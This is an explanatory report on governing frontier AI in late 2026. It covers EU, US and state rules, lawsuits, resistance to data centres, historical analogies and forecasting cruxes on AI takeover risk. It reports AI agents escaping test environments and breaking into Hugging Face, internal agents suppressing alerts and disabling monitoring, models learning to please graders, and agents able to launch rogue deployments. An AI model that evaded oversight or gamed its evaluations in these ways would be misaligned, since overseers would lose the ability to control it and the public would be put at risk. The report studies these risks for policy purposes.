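The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

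The summer's break-ins are the first hard case. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and demanded more, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The office asks developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. Formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

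The Act does fairly well on enforcement and reach. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its September sales rate. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The duties apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

The EU AI Act's weak point is its coverage. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines two research exemptions: one for AI that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and one for research, testing and development that takes place before a company sells a system or puts it into service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models in a security test, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins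 could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act probably applies once a company uses a model for its own work, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo favours this reading, as do Kwon and Casper (2026) in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They also doubt that a company could claim the scientific exemption for a model that helps build its next product. Pistillo compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. By that standard, the exemption would cover training a small model to misbehave in order to study it, but not finding a better way to train the next flagship model.

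These questions remain untested, and it is unclear whether the words "in the Union" cover a model that staff use only in California. Even if the Act applies, regulators would learn little about such a model, because developers must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a model they use only internally, they mainly have to provide a general description of their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

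The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure. An amendment in force since July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay leaves people less protected if AI that runs vital services fails. It matters much less for a takeover that starts inside a developer, because the duties on general-purpose models are already in force.

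### Federal action in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which planned a voluntary framework for showing the government new models before release. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government would have up to 30 days to review each model, which PBS says is less time than some in the industry had expected.

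The order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose licensing lawfully. But the order also calls for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the episode chaotic. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

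The US government can take a leading model off the market within days, without a new law. This is a strong power, but the government used it on Fable 5 only after Anthropic had released the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, without formal testing or an agreed danger threshold. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said in remarks reported by PYMNTS that the government had not hired the experts it needed to make such decisions.

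The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers it voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. The rules might be strict, but outsiders can't check them against the four tests while they remain secret. A review before release would also miss an agent that escapes during an earlier test, or a model that helps train its successor but is never released.

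Rules for companies may not restrain a government that wants to use AI itself. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the danger is that a small group uses AI to seize power, limits on how governments may use AI matter more than rules about product releases.

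### State laws and California's lawsuit

California and New York have come closest to regulating internal deployment. Both states require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The companies must also send the state a confidential summary of these risks every quarter. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

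Kwon and Casper find several gaps in the two state laws. Companies must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The summaries don't have to include test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Each company also decides when it has changed a model enough to disclose the change. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it every day in February and have a much more capable system by March without telling anyone. METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in pace, so one quarterly report may now cover almost six months of progress at the old rate. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors at American power stations, and those inspectors have live access to monitoring data.

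These state laws may not last. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

California is also using older, general laws. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces this problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone,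 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, but the court might count violations differently. A court order could matter much more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors models before release. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The lawsuit therefore does well on coverage, but any order would come months after the attack and would bind only one company.

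### Proposals and promises

Several broader plans appeared in November 2026. The details below come from The Next Web's reports on the Paris Call and OpenAI's proposal, Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office.

| Plan | What it would do | Who supports it | What is missing |
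|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Deadlines and common limits on risk |
| UN appeal | A global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, within a year | Secretary-General António Guterres | An agreed text |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Britain, which will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027 | Agreement from other countries |
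| OpenAI's capability limits | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could pass only with adequate safeguards | OpenAI's leaders; Anthropic has offered to collaborate | An agreed measure and a way to enforce it |

The Paris Call covers too few of the countries and companies that matter, because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Manchester Compact could include more of those countries, since the United States and China belong to the G20, but so far it is only an aim. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

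OpenAI's proposal is the most interesting on coverage and timing. A limit on a trained model's ability could apply before release, when the model might already be helping to build its successor. But that ability is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls as predictions improve. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

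Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could be dangerous, given Højmark and colleagues' evidence that it can teach a model to please its grader. It is still encouraging that two leading competitors are publicly discussing how to slow down together, but an agreement would need more than a shared measure.

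Companies find it hard to keep promises that their rivals haven't made. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company that pauses by itself falls behind its rivals and removes only its own share of the danger. A promise to pause if others do the same is easier to keep, but each company then needs a way to check whether the others have paused.

### China and models anyone can download

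Reach is the hardest test to pass because of competition with China. In May, Trump declined to sign an earlier version of his order because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Stratfor warned that limiting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones.

A rule can lower the risk without binding every developer. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. A rule that makes eight of them safe lowers it to about 2%. But the benefit is smaller if the other two speed up because their rivals have slowed down, or if they were the most reckless to begin with.

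How long a slowdown by American companies would delay everyone else depends partly on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese companies had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those companies called it one of several factors.

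Distillation makes it harder to confine dangerous abilities to a few companies, but it also makes imitators partly dependent on the leaders. If Chinese developers were six months behind and needed no help from American models, an American pause would delay the most advanced AI by only about six months. If they relied heavily on distillation, the delay could be much longer, because they would have no better American models to copy.

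Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer can't take them back, so a rule that takes effect after publication comes too late to control the model itself. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, writes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US government only a narrow legal path to regulating open-weight models.

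### Reactors, cloning and the ozone layer

Governments have slowed or contained other technologies, and three cases suggest what made that possible.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Human cloning | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there only a few large producers? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for the largest models, no for copies |
| Can outsiders detect violations? | Usually | With difficulty | Yes, by testing the air | They can find data centres but not see what runs in them |
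| Is it easy to do without? | Fairly, with other sources of power | Yes | Yes, once substitutes existed | No |
| How bad could one violation be? | A regional disaster | Harm to a few people | A little more damage | Possibly a catastrophe |

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors. High costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. The slowdown was not worldwide. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China later built dozens of reactors.

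Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Many countries banned human cloning, but there was also little money in it and most scientists thought it was wrong. AI regulators lack those two big advantages. Even a widely accepted rule can fail to stop one person, as it did when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies. He announced their birth in 2018 and went to prison only afterwards.

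The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, they used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

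Like nuclear power and ozone-depleting chemicals, AI depends on physical things that governments can count and inspect. The largest training runs need huge data centres and advanced chips that only a few companies can make. But AI has enormous commercial value and no obvious substitute. The level of compliance that saved the ozone layer also might not be enough for AI, because a single misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by itself, whereas 5% of producers ignoring the ozone treaty would cause only roughly 5% of the damage.

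### Imperfect rules with the same gap

Supporters of regulation can argue that imperfect rules still help. Disclosure requirements can expose problems early. Euractiv, which covered the EU's first demands to AI developers in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The prospect of fines and lawsuits also gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards before anyone orders them to.

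Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on controlling developers. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends policies that reduce uncertainty about AI's risks and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. Resilience covers more cases than controls on developers, because a hospital that fixes its software is safer no matter who built the AI that attacks it. But resilience offers much less protection against an AI that people can no longer stop.

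Several imperfect rules can together give strong protection if they have different gaps. Suppose three rules each prevent 30% of the risk. If their gaps are unrelated, together they leave 0.7³, or about 34%, of the risk, and an estimated 6% chance of catastrophe falls to about 2.1%. If all three miss the same 70%, it falls only to 4.2%.

For a takeover that starts inside a developer, the rules of December 2026 look closer to the second case. The EU's exemptions are in dispute, the American framework centres on releases, and the states rely on summaries that companies write themselves. Regulators could narrow that gap by placing inspectors inside the largest AI companies, as they already do at nuclear power stations, and giving them access to unreleased models. The United States could do this for its own companies without waiting for a global treaty, but Congress would probably have to pass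 a law.

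## Whether public resistance can slow AI

Congress is unlikely to put inspectors inside AI companies unless voters demand it. People can also slow AI without a new law, because the companies need land, electricity, customers, staff and investors. The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether resistance slows the training of new models, their release or their adoption.

### What voters want and how much they care

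Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

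Votes are better evidence of how much people care than complaints to a pollster, which take little effort. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters in November's midterm elections called data centres a major or crucial factor. But people can dislike data centres without worrying about superintelligence. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes an election decided by affordability. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) reports that residents complain about strain on the electricity grid, water use, noise and loss of land, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. This kind of resistance makes AI less dangerous only if developers run short of places to train it.

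### Data centres

By August more than 500 American towns and counties had banned or restricted new data centres. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put a one-year freeze on environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Some New York lawmakers want tighter rules, and in December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

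Estimates of the damage to the industry vary widely. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) give figures for projects that opponents blocked or delayed. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cover projects that developers or local governments canceled. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware) describes an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which checked each project in the areas with moratoriums.

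| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled after local opposition | About $130 billion |
| McLaren | July to September | Stopped after local opposition | 16 projects, $64 billion |
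| Tom's Hardware | October | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to be late | 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts |

Two trackers' figures for cancelled data center projects over the same three months differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. Cancellations may also overstate the capacity lost, since the developer can often build in another county. SemiAnalysis found that most moratoriums did not affect the site, permit or timeline of projects already planned, but its audit left out a wider permit freeze in Texas, the largest American market.

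Meanwhile the industry keeps building. Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets vacant.

The November elections could make the opposition much more effective. New governors in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico had promised to stop or pause data centre construction, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to prolong existing pauses. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that about 40% of the country's pending capacity is in states whose new governors made such promises. Voters also backed 46 local measures against data centres, including at least 17 bans on large ones. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq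 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4%.

The best estimate of the possible delay comes from *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published two days before the election. It argued that opponents were too late to have much effect on 2027, because builders had already started on about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states. It forecast that the United States would add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which nobody had started building. About 30 gigawatts of that was in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause.

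If all 30 gigawatts were delayed by a year and developers replaced none of it elsewhere, the United States would add only about half of what it had planned for 2028, which would put construction nearly six months behind schedule. If only the Texas share were delayed, construction would fall three to four months behind. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race there, had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules, which could extend the current freeze to about a year. Both estimates are high because some projects already have the permits they need.

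Companies would also choose how to allocate scarce compute. The largest training run of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts, much less than the United States plans to add in 2028 alone. A company that put winning the race first could protect its training runs and charge customers more. Opposition to data centres might therefore slow adoption more than it slows the development of dangerous models, although a shortage of compute for experiments would slow research too.

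### Customers, workers and courts

Consumers are using AI more, even though many dislike it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. In a survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, yet young people have kept adopting it.

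Even a large boycott would cause only a short delay while revenue is growing quickly. If a company's revenue tripled every year and a fifth of its customers left for good (both numbers are invented), it would reach any given level of revenue about two and a half months late.

Strikes and professional rules mainly slow adoption, one occupation at a time. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. Courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, even if AI wrote it. If a rule reserves a tenth of the work for people, the whole job can get at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. These protections are strongest while employers still need the workers, and they don't apply to research inside an AI company, where few staff belong to a union.

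A lawsuit could in theory stop training. On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about their technology. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and lists recursive self-improvement among five allegedly unlawful practices, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

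No court had ruled on the case by mid-November, and the companies would certainly appeal an order to stop. If the suit had a 5% chance of halting development for a year (an invented figure), the expected delay would be less than three weeks, and developers outside the suit could use that time to catch up. Earlier private lawsuits have cost developers money without stopping any of them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, about eight days of the company's revenue at its September 2026 rate.

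### Resignations and open letters

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

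A few resignations barely affect the pace of research. If a tenth of a company's researchers left and nobody replaced them, research effort would fall by about 6%, using the exponent of 0.55 for labour in Greenblatt's formula. The effect will shrink as AI does more of the work. Staff have real power only when most of them act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within a week. Nobody has organised anything similar to stop a training run.

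In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. But if the people who leave are mostly those who would have objected to reckless decisions, the company becomes much less cautious but only slightly slower. However, former employees can talk more freely to journalists and legislators.

Open letters have a poor record of slowing AI directly. In March 2023 thousands of people, including many AI researchers, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading company paused. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners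 sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic still went public, so the statement did not stop it from raising money, though regulators and future plaintiffs may cite it.

### How opponents slowed nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power have shown that resistance can stop a technology that governments and large companies both want, but it took them a long time. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, and utilities ordered more and more reactors until the early 1970s. Orders stopped in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, because of rising costs and weak demand as well as protest. In Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975. The country's last three reactors closed 48 years later, in 2023, after the Greens had entered government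 and the Fukushima disaster in Japan had turned the Greens' political opponents against nuclear power.

Protest worked best where a project needed someone's permission. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an evacuation plan for every nuclear reactor. The county around the Shoreham reactor on Long Island refused to take part in one, and the reactor never went into commercial service, though the utility had spent about $6 billion on it. Austria built a reactor and then held a referendum in 1978, in which 50.5% voted against switching it on. Delay also helped opponents, because utilities had to pay interest on unfinished reactors for years.

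Opponents of data centres have the same kind of power over permits, and delay is at least as costly for AI companies, whose chips go out of date quickly. The movement is also growing faster than the anti-nuclear movement did. Stan reports that by June it had 833 groups in 49 states, about twice as many as before. But cancelling a reactor removed the danger of an accident at that site. If a town blocks a data centre, the developer can train the same model elsewhere, and the town's residents will face the same risk. To reduce that risk, opponents would have to stop most large sites at once or persuade governments to limit training.

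### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can be self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if nobody reacted, and that each percentage point in a widely believed forecast prompts enough precautions to remove one percentage point of risk. A forecast of 20% would then lower the risk to zero, and a forecast of zero would leave it at 20%. Only a forecast of 10% would match the resulting risk. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a matching forecast exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with what they hear.

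Reassuring forecasts can make people less careful. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that many left-wing writers have talked themselves into doing nothing, because if AI is fake, nobody needs to regulate it. In autumn 2025, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out, one magazine predicted that progress would stall. This criticism doesn't apply to forecasters such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change but still want governments to prepare for harm. Alarm can also backfire, because officials who believe superintelligence is close may hurry to build it before a rival does.

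It is hard to score a forecaster whose warning people heeded. The fairest method is to ask in advance for two forecasts, one assuming people respond to the warning and one assuming they don't, and to define what counts as a response. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 2% if they require independent inspections by 2028. If the inspections happen and no catastrophe follows, only the 2% forecast should be scored, because the condition for the other was never met. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). The 2% forecast gets an error of 0.0004, while the 20% forecast would get 0.04, a hundred times as much.

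The rule also stops forecasters from excusing a failed forecast by claiming that the warning worked. They can always claim this if they didn't say beforehand what response would be enough.

Comparisons can sometimes show whether the 20% was right, which scoring the 2% can't do. Before 2000, some countries spent much less than the United States on repairing old software, yet they also had few serious failures. This suggests the worst predictions about the turn of the year were exaggerated, even though programmers did fix real faults. The warnings about the ozone layer hold up much better, because scientists measured both the damage and the chemicals causing it. For AI, a similar test would compare developers that adopted a precaution with developers that didn't. If both had equally few serious incidents after several years of similar use, the forecast of disaster without that precaution would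 look too high.

### Whether a smaller disaster would be enough

Many people who expect limited impact think a smaller disaster would frighten governments into acting before a larger one. Carlsmith gave this as one reason to doubt that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. The response to thalidomide offers some support for this view. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where regulators had never approved it. Congress still tightened American drug law in October 1962, less than a year after the German manufacturer withdrew the drug.

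But often only the people hurt by a warning learn from it. After SARS hit Taiwan hard in 2003, the island prepared for the next epidemic. It recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in all of 2020. Most countries that had escaped SARS were far less prepared.

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 drew a faster response than most new technologies have. Within about three months, European regulators had demanded documents and the heads of some AI companies had called for a slowdown. California and the nonprofits had both sued by mid-November. Yet public opinion hardly moved. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, and AP-NORC found 64% two months after it. The questions differed slightly, but a large shift would probably have shown up. The companies also kept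 releasing stronger models, and no government passed a binding limit on training.

This is only moderate evidence against the idea, because the break-ins killed nobody and did little lasting damage. A disaster that killed thousands would surely provoke a much stronger reaction. The events of 2026 still suggest that a small incident is not enough, so the idea depends on a disaster large enough to force governments to act but small enough for people to recover from.

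Such a disaster may not happen if a misaligned system hides its aims or if people lose their influence gradually. The first attack with an AI-designed virus might also be the worst.

People may also react to the wrong cause. After a break-in, a company can fix its test environment and leave the model's aims unchanged. Voters angry about electricity bills can block a data centre without affecting the models already running in another one. Fear can also speed up development. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by spending more on rockets and missiles. A major cyberattack by a foreign government's AI could persuade American leaders to build stronger systems with fewer checks.

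Action also takes time. Suppose the gap between the smaller disaster and the larger one is equally likely to be any length up to six years, and that an effective response takes two years. The response would then come in time in two-thirds of cases. If AI progressed twice as fast, the gap would be at most three years, and the response would come in time in only one-third of cases. Lawmakers could improve those odds by drafting the rules beforehand, so that they would only have to vote on them after a disaster.

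## Choosing observations that would tell the forecasts apart

Forecasters who disagree about the risk need to agree on observations that would tell their forecasts apart, because argument alone has changed few of their minds. Legislators who draft a law before a disaster similarly need a trigger, an agreed measurement for deciding when to pass it.

A good indicator has four properties. The two forecasts predict clearly different values for it, so its likelihood ratio is far from 1. Someone can measure it within a year or two. AI companies can't easily improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. And it changes before the harm occurs, while people can still respond.

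Few measures do well on all four criteria. A count of people killed by AI would separate the forecasts better than anything else, but it would come too late. Scores on programming tests come early, but developers train their models to raise them, and almost everyone expects the scores to keep rising.

The outcome also has to be uncertain. If AI agents seized a nuclear power station next year, most sceptics would change their minds. But hardly anyone expects that, so we would learn almost nothing from a year in which it didn't happen. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute call such events red flags. They looked instead for questions whose answers would change beliefs the most on average, weighting each possible change by its probability.

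### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's 2022 tournament barely brought the views of superforecasters and AI experts closer together, as its 2025 journal article on the tournament confirmed. Some readers blamed superficial discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. This attempt used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on evidence that would change their minds.

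The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views.

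| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
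| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, so the 20% probably understates how much the concerned group feared losing control.

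By the end, members of each group could explain the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not account for the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so mainly because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

### How the participants scored their cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Four questions then got about an hour of work per person. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was by 2030, and how high they would put the risk if the answer was "yes".

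The organisers compared each question with an oracle that simply revealed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. They give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain finding has a 20% chance of turning up. If it does, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Information theory offers a standard way to measure what the answer is worth. The uncertainty in a probability p, in bits, is:

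H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An estimate of 25% leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, all of which the oracle would remove. Learning the answer to the question would leave an average of 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), or 0.77 bits. That is a reduction of 0.04 bits, so the question is about 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

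A second score measured whether an answer would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant closer to agreement. One of the best questions was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could autonomously copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned participants would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one.

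For the median pair, the answer would shrink the gap by about 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Halving the gap would take about 13 equally good, independent questions.

The other top questions differed between the groups. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from the development of lethal technologies or from AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. People in both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities were poor cruxes, although much of the public argument is about those two subjects.

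The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, and their estimates of the risk of severe harm over a thousand years were 30% and 40%. The sceptics spread that risk over centuries, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100. They also read history differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often meant extinction for less intelligent animals. Few observations before 2030 could settle this disagreement. But one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so it may matter less for policy than it seems.

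The question about METR has since become more pressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these companies' agents plausibly had a reason to launch a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge, and could plausibly have done so.

A strict judge would not count that as a "yes", because starting such a group is easier than keeping it going after people try to shut it down. The question's wording is also ambiguous. Avoiding shutdown could mean renting computers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that goes down, or it could mean breaking into guarded data centres, which is much harder. Still, the finding should make the 2023 sceptics a little more worried, and it gives the concerned participants less reason to relax.

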